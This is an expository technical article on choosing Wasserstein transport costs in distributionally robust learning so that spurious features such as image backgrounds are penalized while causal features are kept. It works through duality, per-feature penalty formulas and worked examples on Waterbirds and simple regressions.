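# Choosing Wasserstein transport costs that encode which features may shift

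## What a transport cost decides in robust learning

Wasserstein robust learning trains a predictive model for data that may differ from the training data. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average loss on the training data. Wasserstein robust learning picks the model with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of distributions near the training data. Nearness depends on the transport cost, a function that assigns a value to every possible change to a data point. Assigning small values to some changes and large values to others therefore determines which shifts the model is protected against.

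### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, now a common test case, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. An image network trained by ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training data. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was 60.0%.

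Later models still have the problem. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for ERM, and 33.4% after they removed the two rare combinations from the training data. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, reached 70.6% without any training on the task, despite a prompt to ignore the background.

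Methods that supply information about the background do much better. Roder and Schweighofer used 287 partly hand-labelled images to train a second network that separates bird from background, then pasted the birds onto other backgrounds. This brought worst-group accuracy to about 92% with no rare combinations in the training set. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, passed 90% under the same condition by using synthetic images to split a vision-language model's representation of a scene into foreground and background parts. When every training waterbird is over water, a model can't learn from the labels whether the bird or the water matters. Somebody has to supply that information, and a transport cost is one way to do so.

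A *feature* is any quantity the model can use as input, such as a column in a table or a measurement that a network extracts from an image's pixels. An *environment* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a period or a region. A *spurious feature*, such as the background of an image, predicts the target in training through a relation that can change in deployment. A *stable feature* keeps the same relation to the target across the environments considered. A *causal feature* is a direct cause of the target. Roder and Schweighofer, for example, assume that the foreground of an image causes its label.

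Causal and stable features overlap because the target, given all of its direct causes, keeps the same distribution when somebody intervenes on any other variable. The complete set of causal features is therefore stable across environments that differ only by such interventions, though an incomplete set may not be. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this invariance into a statistical method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Stability does not prove causation, however. A mark left by one brand of scanner can track a diagnosis in every hospital studied because all of them bought that brand. From here on, $Y$ is the target, $S$ the causal features and $V$ the spurious ones.

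### From prices to an ambiguity set

A data point is $z=(x,y)$, with features $x$ and target value $y$. The *transport cost* $c(z,z')$ is the penalty for moving one unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$. It is never negative, is zero when $z'=z$, and may be infinite.

To get from prices for points to a distance between distributions, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the picture of two piles of sand. One pile has the shape of distribution $P$, the other that of $Q$. A *coupling* is a plan for turning the first into the second, and it fixes how much sand travels from each origin to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of pairs $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ has distribution $P$ and $Z'$ has distribution $Q$. The *transport distance* is the bill for the cheapest plan:

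$$D_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[c(Z,Z')\big],$$

where $\Gamma(P,Q)$ is the set of all couplings. If $c$ is the $p$-th power of a metric, the $p$-th root of this quantity is the $p$-Wasserstein distance. Researchers use the name Wasserstein more loosely, for costs that are not metrics as well.

Let $P_N$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $N$ training points the weight $1/N$. The *ambiguity set* contains every distribution within transport distance $\delta$ of it, and the budget $\delta$ is the *radius*. For a model with parameters $\beta$ and loss $\ell$, Wasserstein robust learning solves the min-max problem

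$$\min_{\beta}\ \sup_{Q:\,D_c(P_N,Q)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\beta;Z)\big].$$

People often interpret this as a game in which the learner chooses $\beta$, and then an adversary with a budget of $\delta$ rearranges the data to raise the learner's loss as much as possible.

A simplified version of the bird problem shows how transport costs shape the set. Suppose half of the photographs show waterbirds, the bird always matches the label, and the background matches it in 95% of cases. Labels cannot change, and swapping a background costs 1. With a radius of 0.45, the adversary can move 45% of all photographs from matching to mismatched backgrounds. The background then matches the label in only half of the photographs, so it carries no information about the label. If a swap costs 10 instead, the same shift costs 4.5 and falls outside the set, because the adversary can now alter only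 4.5% of the photographs. At this radius, only the lower swap cost protects against a shift that makes the background uninformative.

Some ambiguity sets cannot produce such a shift. Chen and Paschalidis (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Learning* that a set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference between distributions, can only reweight the observed training points. It therefore cannot create a waterbird on land if no training photograph shows one. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, has a similar limit because it guards only against mixtures of groups already present in the data. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, its worst-group accuracy dropped from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set no longer included the rare combinations. Transport can create the missing points, provided that the features separate bird from background.

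### Holding the label fixed

The usual transport cost in supervised learning is a norm on the features combined with a ban on changing the label:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\|_q^2 & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'.\end{cases}$$

Some transport costs use the norm without squaring it, and some replace the ban on label flips with a finite penalty $\kappa$. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026) does both for machine-fault data in which different sites label faults inconsistently. Its cost is $\|x-x'\|$, plus $\kappa$ if the label changes. With a radius of $\delta$, the adversary can therefore flip at most a fraction $\delta/\kappa$ of the labels. As $\kappa$ grows, the cost approaches the ban.

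Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give two reasons for the ban on moving labels. It often simplifies the mathematics, and it expresses trust in the process that generates $Y$ once $X$ is known. The second reason needs some care, because moving $x$ while keeping $y$ fixed changes the relation between features and label. Whether the result is believable depends on which feature moved.

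Suppose that $Y=f(S)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is a fixed mechanism and $\varepsilon$ is noise, and that $V$ is merely associated with $Y$. Changing only the spurious part of a training point $(s,v,y)$ gives a new point $(s,v',y)$ that still satisfies $y=f(s)+\varepsilon$ with the same noise. In the bird data, the new point might be a gull in a bamboo forest labeled "waterbird", which is rare in training but possible. In a distribution with many such points, the training association between $V$ and $Y$ no longer holds, and this can happen in deployment.

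If only the causal part changes, from $s$ to $s'$, the noise would have to absorb the whole difference $f(s)-f(s')$ for $(s',v,y)$ to come from the same mechanism. The result is like a picture of a sparrow labeled "waterbird". *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which also uses the bird example as motivation, argues that the target should change when stable features do. The learner has no way of knowing the target's new value, so training on the changed features with the old label teaches the model something false. This motivates the proposal to give changes in $S$ a high transport cost and changes in $V$ a low one.

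The argument depends on the mechanism from $S$ to $Y$ being the same in deployment as in training. If doctors redefine a disease, patients with unchanged symptoms receive different diagnoses, and a cost that forbids changes to symptoms or diagnosis excludes that shift. Measurement error also weakens the argument, since the recorded value of $S$ can change when $Y$ does not. Even when the mechanism is constant, if changes to $S$ and $Y$ both have infinite cost, every distribution in the ambiguity set has the same joint distribution of $S$ and $Y$ as the training data. The set then covers new backgrounds but not a new mix of species.

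### Finding the worst case point by point

The min-max problem asks for a search over infinitely many distributions. A result called strong duality turns it into a search around each training point:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_c(P_N,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\beta;Z)\big]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sup_{z}\big[\ell(\beta;z)-\lambda\,c(z_i,z)\big]\Big\}.$$

For each training point $z_i$, the dual takes the highest loss that any replacement $z$ can give after subtracting $\lambda$ times the transport cost of moving $z_i$ to $z$. It then averages these values, adds $\lambda\delta$, and minimizes the total over $\lambda$, which converts transport cost into units of loss. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves the equality for any positive radius and any measurable transport cost,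 under a technical measurability condition. The result allows infinite transport costs, which are already needed here to keep the label fixed.

The stripped-down bird problem offers a check. Consider the rule "water means waterbird", and count each mistake as a loss of 1. The rule is wrong on 5% of the training photographs. On each of the other 95%, swapping the background at a price of 1 raises the loss from 0 to 1, a net gain of $1-\lambda$ whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. The right-hand side is therefore

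$$0.45\lambda+0.05+0.95\max(0,\,1-\lambda),$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 0.50. That agrees with the direct count: 5% of photographs wrong already, plus the 45% that the adversary can afford to alter. For linear models with common losses, the search around each point has a closed-form answer, and the worst case becomes a penalty on the model's coefficients.

### When every feature is equally cheap

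An *isotropic cost* is the same for a change of given size in any feature direction. An *anisotropic cost* varies by feature or direction. A *feature-restricted cost* is the extreme anisotropic case, in which the cost of changing some features is infinite, so only the others can change.

Suppose that changing the bird in the example has the same transport cost as changing the background, 1 per change. A rule that uses only the bird makes no mistakes in training and would make none under any change of background. But the adversary can now use its budget to replace gulls with sparrows while keeping the label, so the rule's worst-case error is 0.45, barely better than the 0.50 from always answering "waterbird" whatever the photograph. If changing the bird has infinite cost, the bird rule's worst-case error is 0, while the background rule's is still 0.50.

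This is what researchers mean when they call a robust model overly pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues use the phrase for models trained to handle implausible distributions because the ambiguity set is very general. Liu and colleagues mention, as an extreme outcome, a classifier that gives every class the same probability. Shrinking the radius doesn't really solve the problem. Under an isotropic cost, a radius large enough to allow a big change in the background also allows an equally big change in the bird, and a radius small enough to prevent that change in the bird also prevents it in the background.

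A cost that treats all features equally still depends on their units and on the choice of norm. Converting a feature from kilograms to grams multiplies every change in it by a thousand, so Chen and Paschalidis assume standardized data before they discuss costs. They hold that the cost should reflect what is known about the data. For example, they suggest a maximum norm when only a few variables determine the outcome, and a Euclidean norm when nearly all of them do. Neither norm distinguishes features that may shift from features that will not.

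Liu and colleagues built a small regression problem to show the effect. The target follows $Y=5S+S^2+\varepsilon$ in every environment, while the spurious feature follows $V=\alpha Y+\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ differs between environments. They trained linear models on 180 points with $\alpha=1$ and 20 points with $\alpha=-0.1$, then tested them at values of $\alpha$ from −2 to 2. ERM gave $V$ a large coefficient and did badly where $\alpha$ had changed. Wasserstein robust learning with an isotropic cost had steadier errors across the test environments, but its average error was much higher than ERM's. As the radius grew, the coefficient on $V$ shrank as intended, but the coefficient on $S$ also shrank.

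## How a transport cost becomes a penalty on each feature (2016–2019)

A closed formula explains why a larger radius shrank both coefficients in the regression problem of Liu and colleagues. For linear regression with squared loss, the worst case over the ambiguity set depends only on the ordinary training error and the size of the coefficients. The size of the coefficients enters as a *dual penalty*, and the transport cost determines how much each coefficient adds to it. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) derived the formula for isotropic costs in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. Their argument needs only one change to cover anisotropic costs.

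### The isotropic case, step by step

The model predicts $\beta^\top x$, and its loss is $(y-\beta^\top x)^2$. The transport cost is the squared Euclidean distance between feature vectors, and labels cannot change. Let $e_i=y_i-\beta^\top x_i$ be the residual of training point $i$, and let $\Delta$ be the change that the adversary makes to its features. The new residual is $e_i-\beta^\top\Delta$, so the search around each point in the dual becomes

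$$\sup_{\Delta}\Big[(e_i-\beta^\top\Delta)^2-\lambda\|\Delta\|_2^2\Big].$$

The loss depends on $\Delta$ only through the product $\beta^\top\Delta$, and the cost depends only on the length of $\Delta$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

$$|\beta^\top\Delta|\le\|\beta\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2,$$

with equality when $\Delta$ points along $\beta$ or directly against it. For a given length, the adversary therefore does best to move the point along this line, in whichever direction enlarges the residual. Writing $t$ for the length leaves a problem in one variable:

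$$\sup_{t\ge 0}\Big[(|e_i|+t\|\beta\|_2)^2-\lambda t^2\Big]=e_i^2+\sup_{t\ge 0}\Big[2|e_i|\,\|\beta\|_2\,t-(\lambda-\|\beta\|_2^2)\,t^2\Big].$$

If $\lambda$ is below $\|\beta\|_2^2$, the expression grows without bound as the move gets longer, so the supremum is infinite. If $\lambda$ is above $\|\beta\|_2^2$, the expression is a parabola with its peak at $t=|e_i|\,\|\beta\|_2/(\lambda-\|\beta\|_2^2)$, and the supremum equals $e_i^2\,\lambda/(\lambda-\|\beta\|_2^2)$.

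Averaging over the training points turns $e_i^2$ into the mean squared error, $\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)$. The remaining task is to choose the multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda>\|\beta\|_2^2}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-\|\beta\|_2^2}\Big\}.$$

With $s=\lambda-\|\beta\|_2^2$, the expression in braces is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)+\delta\|\beta\|_2^2+\delta s+\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)\,\|\beta\|_2^2}{s}.$$

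Only the last two terms depend on $s$. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $s=\|\beta\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)/\delta}$. They then add up to $2\sqrt{\delta}\,\|\beta\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}$, which completes a square:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_c(P_N,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big]=\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\|\beta\|_2\Big)^2.$$

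Suppose the root mean squared error is 1, the coefficient vector $\beta$ has Euclidean norm 2, and the radius $\delta$ is 0.01. The worst-case mean squared error is then $(1+0.1\times 2)^2=1.44$. Because squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers, Wasserstein robust learning here amounts to minimizing $\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\|\beta\|_2$.

The equality holds for every $\beta$ and every radius, whether or not the linear model is correct. It assumes that features can take any real value. When a feature such as pixel brightness has a limited range, the adversary has fewer options and the formula gives an upper bound.

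The same calculation gives the worst shift. At the best multiplier, point $i$ moves a distance of $|e_i|\sqrt{\delta/\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}$. The average squared distance is $\delta$, so the adversary uses its whole budget. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen, 2021) describes using the whole budget as a general property of worst-case distributions, when one exists and the multiplier is positive. In linear regression, all points move parallel to $\beta$, so the features with the largest coefficients change the most. An isotropic cost treats causal features like any others, so the penalty shrinks their coefficients too.

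For other norms, the *dual norm* takes the place of $\|\beta\|_2$:

$$\|\beta\|_*=\sup\{\beta^\top\Delta:\ \|\Delta\|\le 1\}.$$

The penalty measures the largest change in the prediction that a move of length 1 can cause. With Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz, a cost based on the norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ gives a penalty in the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Under the maximum norm, changing every feature by 1 has the same transport cost as changing one feature by 1. The penalty is then the sum of the absolute coefficients, which gives the square-root lasso, an established method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

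In 2016, Blanchet and colleagues used the formula mainly to choose the strength of regularization without cross-validation. They took the smallest radius at which, with a chosen level of confidence, the true coefficients are optimal for some distribution in the ambiguity set. On a diabetes dataset with 142 training samples, this gave a test error of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for regression without a penalty. This radius covers sampling error and, under the squared cost, shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. A larger training set does not reduce the shift caused by a change of hospital or scanner, so protecting against deployment shifts requires choosing the radius another way.

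### A separate price for each feature

In *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) replaced the Euclidean cost with the Mahalanobis cost $\Delta^\top\Lambda\Delta$, with $\Lambda$ symmetric positive definite. The diagonal entry $\Lambda_{jj}$ is the transport cost of changing feature $j$ by one unit, and the off-diagonal entries adjust the cost when several features change together. They estimated $\Lambda$ from labels by metric learning, but the penalty formula holds for any symmetric positive definite matrix.

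Only the Cauchy–Schwarz step changes. Splitting the product with the square root of $\Lambda$ gives

$$\beta^\top\Delta=(\Lambda^{-1/2}\beta)^\top(\Lambda^{1/2}\Delta)\le\sqrt{\beta^\top\Lambda^{-1}\beta}\ \sqrt{\Delta^\top\Lambda\Delta}.$$

The second factor is the square root of the transport cost. The first, written $\|\beta\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$, takes the place of $\|\beta\|_2$ in every later step, so the worst case is

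$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\|\beta\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\Big)^2.$$

If $\Lambda$ is diagonal, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{\beta_j^2}{\Lambda_{jj}}}.$$

A feature's transport cost is in the denominator of its penalty, so the lower the cost, the heavier the penalty. Quadrupling the cost halves the penalty weight. If two features have transport costs of 100 and 1, a coefficient of 1 on the first counts as much as a coefficient of 0.1 on the second.

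The adversary's behavior explains the inverse relation. In the worst case, feature $j$ changes by an amount proportional to $\beta_j/\Lambda_{jj}$. The adversary therefore makes the largest changes to features with low transport costs and large coefficients. Moving weight from these features to ones with higher transport costs lowers the penalty, although it may raise the training error.

Statisticians call it adaptive regularization when a penalty weights each coefficient differently, and have used versions of it since Hoerl and Kennard's 1970 work on ridge regression. Blanchet and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that variables with little explanatory power usually get heavy penalties. Protecting against shifts requires a different rule. The background in the bird photographs explains much of the label in training, but it should have a low transport cost, and so a heavy penalty, because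 its relation to the label can change.

Under an isotropic cost, a feature's units determine the transport cost of shifting it, even if nobody chose them for that purpose. Multiplying each feature by $\sqrt{\Lambda_{jj}}$ and then applying an isotropic cost gives the same ambiguity set as applying the diagonal cost to the original features. Switching a feature from kilograms to grams under an isotropic cost therefore divides its weight in the penalty by a thousand.

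Off-diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are useful when features shift together. Suppose two sensors record temperature, and a recalibration could raise both readings by the same amount. A suitable $\Lambda$ assigns a low transport cost to equal changes and a high one to opposite changes. The penalty then applies mainly to the sum of the two coefficients and very little to their difference, so the model can still use the gap between the readings.

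The 2021 tutorial by Blanchet and colleagues considers a transport cost that also lets the label change, $\|x-x'\|_q^2+a\,(y-y')^2$. An infinite $a$ restores the ban on changing labels. Applying the steps above to the features and label together gives the penalty $\sqrt{\delta}\sqrt{\|\beta\|_p^2+1/a}$. The label acts as an extra feature with a fixed coefficient. The $1/a$ term makes the penalty flatter near zero, so a small $a$ shrinks small coefficients less.

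### Infinite prices

As $\Lambda_{jj}$ grows, the term $\beta_j^2/\Lambda_{jj}$ goes to zero, which suggests that a feature with infinite transport cost should drop out of the penalty. Wang, Si and Liu (2026) prove this in a general form in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their method, READ, extends the 2025 conference paper on knowledge-guided robust learning.

They start from an *extended norm* $g$, which is a norm that may take the value infinity. Its dual has the same definition as before:

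$$g_*(\beta)=\sup\{\beta^\top\Delta:\ g(\Delta)\le 1\}.$$

The supremum now covers only changes with a finite price. As a result, $g_*$ is a *seminorm*, which works like a norm but can be zero for a coefficient vector that is not zero. This happens exactly when $\beta$ is orthogonal to every direction in which the adversary can move the data. For linear regression with the cost $g(\Delta)^2$ and fixed labels, the worst case is

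$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\sqrt{\delta}\,g_*(\beta)\Big)^2.$$

If the causal features $S$ have infinite prices and the spurious features $V$ have finite ones, learning reduces to

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j\in V}\frac{\beta_j^2}{\Lambda_{jj}}}.$$

The coefficients on $S$ are not penalized. If a model uses only $S$, its worst-case error equals its training error for any radius, just as the rule based on the bird alone made no mistakes when only backgrounds could change.

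A transport cost of zero has the opposite effect. If the feature can take any value, the adversary can make the loss of any model that uses it arbitrarily large. The learner therefore has to set that feature's coefficient to zero, which is the same as deleting the feature. Transport costs between zero and infinity cover the range between deleting a feature and leaving its coefficient unpenalized.

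An infinite price also removes the stabilizing effect of the penalty. In the diabetes example, regression without any penalty had more than twice the test error of the penalized versions. With many causal features and little data, a high but finite price may predict better, because it still shrinks noisy coefficients a little. The cost that Wang and colleagues use in READ allows for this by adding a surcharge to an ordinary cost. In the simplest Euclidean case, with a surcharge $\tau$ on changes along a unit vector $\theta$, the cost is $\|\Delta\|_2^2+\tau(\theta^\top\Delta)^2$, and the dual norm is

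$$\sqrt{\|\beta_\perp\|_2^2+\frac{(\theta^\top\beta)^2}{1+\tau}},$$

where $\beta_\perp$ is the part of $\beta$ orthogonal to $\theta$. With $\tau=0$ the cost is isotropic. An infinite $\tau$ leaves the part of $\beta$ along $\theta$ unpenalized, and a surcharge of 3 halves its weight.

### Classification and the unsquared cost

For classification, let the label $y$ be $-1$ or $1$ and let $m=y\,\beta^\top x$ be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic regression uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and support vector machines use the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$. Neither loss rises faster than the margin falls, so changing the features by $\Delta$ can raise the loss by at most $\|\beta\|_*\|\Delta\|$.

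Now let the transport cost be the norm $\|\Delta\|$ itself, not its square. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|\beta\|_*$, no move gains more than it costs, and the adversary does best to leave the point alone. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the adversary can make the net gain as large as it likes by moving the point far enough. The dual therefore minimizes $\lambda\delta$ over $\lambda\ge\|\beta\|_*$, and the worst case is

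$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\beta;z_i)+\delta\,\|\beta\|_*.$$

The radius appears in the penalty as $\delta$ instead of $\sqrt\delta$ because the cost is not squared. The 2016 paper by Blanchet and colleagues proves the result for the logistic and hinge losses, and Wang and colleagues extend it to infinite weights. When the weight matrix $\Lambda$ is diagonal and the cost is $\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Lambda\Delta}$, the penalty is $\delta\sqrt{\sum_j\beta_j^2/\Lambda_{jj}}$.

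*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) covers a wider class of losses, convex or not, whose slope is bounded and approaches its maximum far from zero. Its regression result also lets labels move. With absolute error as the loss and $\|x-x'\|+|y-y'|$ as the cost, the penalty is $\delta\max(\|\beta\|_*,1)$. When $\|\beta\|_*$ is below 1, the adversary gains most by changing labels, and the penalty is a constant $\delta$ that does not shrink the coefficients.

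The classification formula fails if the cost is squared. Suppose there is a single training point on the decision boundary, where the margin is 0, and let $\|\beta\|_*=1$ and $\delta=1$. Under the squared cost, the adversary's best option is to move the point a distance of 1, which gives a logistic loss of $\log(1+e)\approx 1.31$. The formula gives $\log 2+1\approx 1.69$, which is correct only for the unsquared cost.

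In the 2017 paper by Blanchet and colleagues, the theorem for logistic regression refers to the squared Mahalanobis cost, but its proof subtracts the unsquared norm and so supports the penalty formula for the unsquared cost. This slip matters to anyone who reads $\delta$ as the size of the shift that the model can withstand, but it matters little to someone who picks the penalty strength by cross-validation, because the penalized problem is the same either way.

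With the unsquared cost, logistic loss and a nonzero $\beta$, no distribution in the ambiguity set attains the worst-case loss. The adversary approaches it by moving an ever smaller share of the data ever farther away. The penalty is exact as a supremum, but it reflects shifts that turn a few points into extreme outliers. A moderate shift across the whole population, with the same transport cost, would increase the loss less.

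### Neural networks and the input gradient

A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature. The closest equivalent is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, $\nabla_x\ell$, which records how fast the loss changes as each input changes. (Ordinary training uses a different gradient, with respect to the model's parameters.) For a small change $\Delta$, the loss rises by about $\nabla_x\ell^\top\Delta$, which is at most $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*\|\Delta\|$. Under a squared cost, the adversary then divides its budget among the training points in proportion to the squares of their gradient norms. This gives

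$$\sup_{Q:\,D_c(P_N,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\beta;Z)]\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\beta;z_i)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big\|\nabla_x\ell(\beta;z_i)\big\|_*^2}.$$

When $\Lambda$ is diagonal, $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^2$ is the sum of $(\partial\ell/\partial x_j)^2/\Lambda_{jj}$ over the inputs. The penalty therefore discourages sensitivity more strongly for inputs with small $\Lambda_{jj}$, just as it discouraged large coefficients on such features in the linear model.

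Gao and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that show how accurate the approximation is. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the error is of order $\delta$ and the penalty of order $\sqrt\delta$, so the error becomes negligible relative to the penalty as the radius shrinks. We can check this with linear regression, where the gradient has norm $2|e_i|\,\|\beta\|_*$ and the penalty is therefore $2\sqrt\delta\,\|\beta\|_*\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}$. The exact formula has one more term, $\delta\|\beta\|_*^2$. In the earlier numerical example, the approximation gives 1.40 and the exact formula gives 1.44.

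For spurious features, though, the relevant radii are often not small. Replacing a lake with a forest changes an image a great deal, and the slope of the loss at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss after the swap. The error bounds for squared costs also do not apply to networks with ReLU activations, because these networks are piecewise linear and their gradients jump at the kinks.

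Confident predictions also weaken the penalty. For logistic loss, the input gradient equals, up to sign, the gradient of the network's score multiplied by the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. Suppose a network relies entirely on the background and gives the wrong label a probability of 0.001 on most training images. Its gradient penalty on those images is tiny, even though a new background would reverse its predictions. The exact penalty for linear classifiers under the unsquared cost, $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, does not shrink when predictions are confident, because it depends only on the coefficients.

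### Fixing the multiplier instead of the radius

Larger changes require a search for the altered data points themselves. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the search manageable by giving up control of the radius. They fix the multiplier $\lambda$ in the dual and solve

$$\min_\beta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_z\big[\ell(\beta;z)-\lambda\,c(z_i,z)\big].$$

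This is called a Lagrangian relaxation. The algorithm changes a training point's features by gradient ascent on the expression in brackets, then updates the network on the altered point with the original label. The experiments use 15 ascent steps per update, and training takes five to ten times as long as with ERM.

Gradient ascent reliably finds the best alteration when the bracketed expression is concave and so has a single peak. This happens when the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough for the curvature of the cost to outweigh that of the loss. In linear regression with the Euclidean cost, the condition is $\lambda>\|\beta\|_2^2$, the same threshold as in the derivation above. Finding the best alteration for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations. They acknowledge that their method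 becomes a heuristic when $\lambda$ is small, which corresponds to large shifts.

Fixing $\lambda$ lets the radius vary with the model. The linear regression formulas show how:

$$\delta=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)\,\|\beta\|_2^2}{(\lambda-\|\beta\|_2^2)^2}.$$

If two models have the same training error, the one with larger coefficients has a larger radius. For a network, the radius is the average cost of the alterations the search finds. If these alterations are true maxima, adding $\lambda$ times this radius to the training objective gives the exact worst case on the training data at that radius. Using any other radius in the sum gives an upper bound on the worst case at that other radius. For the population behind the training data, the guarantee also needs an error term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for practical use in security-critical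 applications.

The method allows infinite transport costs, which prevent a feature from changing. Sinha and colleagues suggest using them to restrict changes to a small region of an image, but their image experiments weight every pixel equally. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all the methods they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Their method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible alterations but did worse against large ones. These tests concern deliberate attacks on individual images and do not show how well the relaxation handles a spurious feature.

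Anisotropic costs make the search harder in one respect. A low price gives the cost little curvature in that direction, so concavity fails there first. In linear regression with diagonal prices, the condition becomes

$$\lambda>\sum_j\frac{\beta_j^2}{\Lambda_{jj}},$$

and a single cheap feature with a moderate coefficient can violate it. A larger $\lambda$ restores concavity but also makes the alterations smaller. The computational guarantee is therefore weakest for large changes in cheap features, which are the changes that a cost designed against spurious features has to cover.

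## When the penalty removes a spurious feature and keeps the causal one

If changing the causal features has infinite cost, a large enough radius sets the coefficient of a spurious feature to exactly zero and leaves the causal coefficient at full size. An example with two features is small enough to check by hand. Let $S$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

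$$Y=S+\varepsilon,\qquad V=Y+\eta.$$

Here $S$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $V$. For instance, $S$ could be exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of the resulting illness, and $V$ a score that a clinic gives the patient afterwards. Another clinic may score patients differently, which makes $V$ spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same structure to show how ordinary training comes to depend on such features.

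### Three ways to train on the same data

A linear model predicts $aS+bV$. Substituting the two equations gives its error,

$$Y-aS-bV=(1-a-b)S+(1-b)\varepsilon-b\eta,$$

and, because the three variables are independent, its mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2+b^2.$$

Suppose that training data are unlimited, so that sampling error plays no part.

ERM minimizes this expression. For any $b$, the best $a$ is $1-b$, which removes the first term. The sum of the other two terms is smallest at $b=0.5$, so ERM gives $S$ and $V$ a weight of 0.5 each, with an error of 0.5. A model that uses $S$ alone has an error of 1. Adding $V$ halves the training error because $V$ carries information about $\varepsilon$, which $S$ lacks. $V$ helps more when the target is noisier. Arjovsky and colleagues let $S$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance $\sigma^2$ and find that least squares gives $V$ a weight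 of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is about 0.91 when $\sigma^2=10$.

Now let changes to $S$ have infinite cost and let $V$ have unit cost. The dual penalty then falls on $V$ alone. The best $a$ is still $1-b$, and what remains is

$$\min_b\ \sqrt{(1-b)^2+b^2}+\sqrt{\delta}\,|b|.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$b=\frac12\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2-\delta}}\right)\quad\text{for }\delta\le 1,$$

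and $b=0$ for any larger radius. At $\delta=0.25$ the coefficient on $V$ is about 0.31 and the coefficient on $S$ is 0.69. At $\delta=1$ they are 0 and 1. All the weight that $V$ loses goes to $S$.

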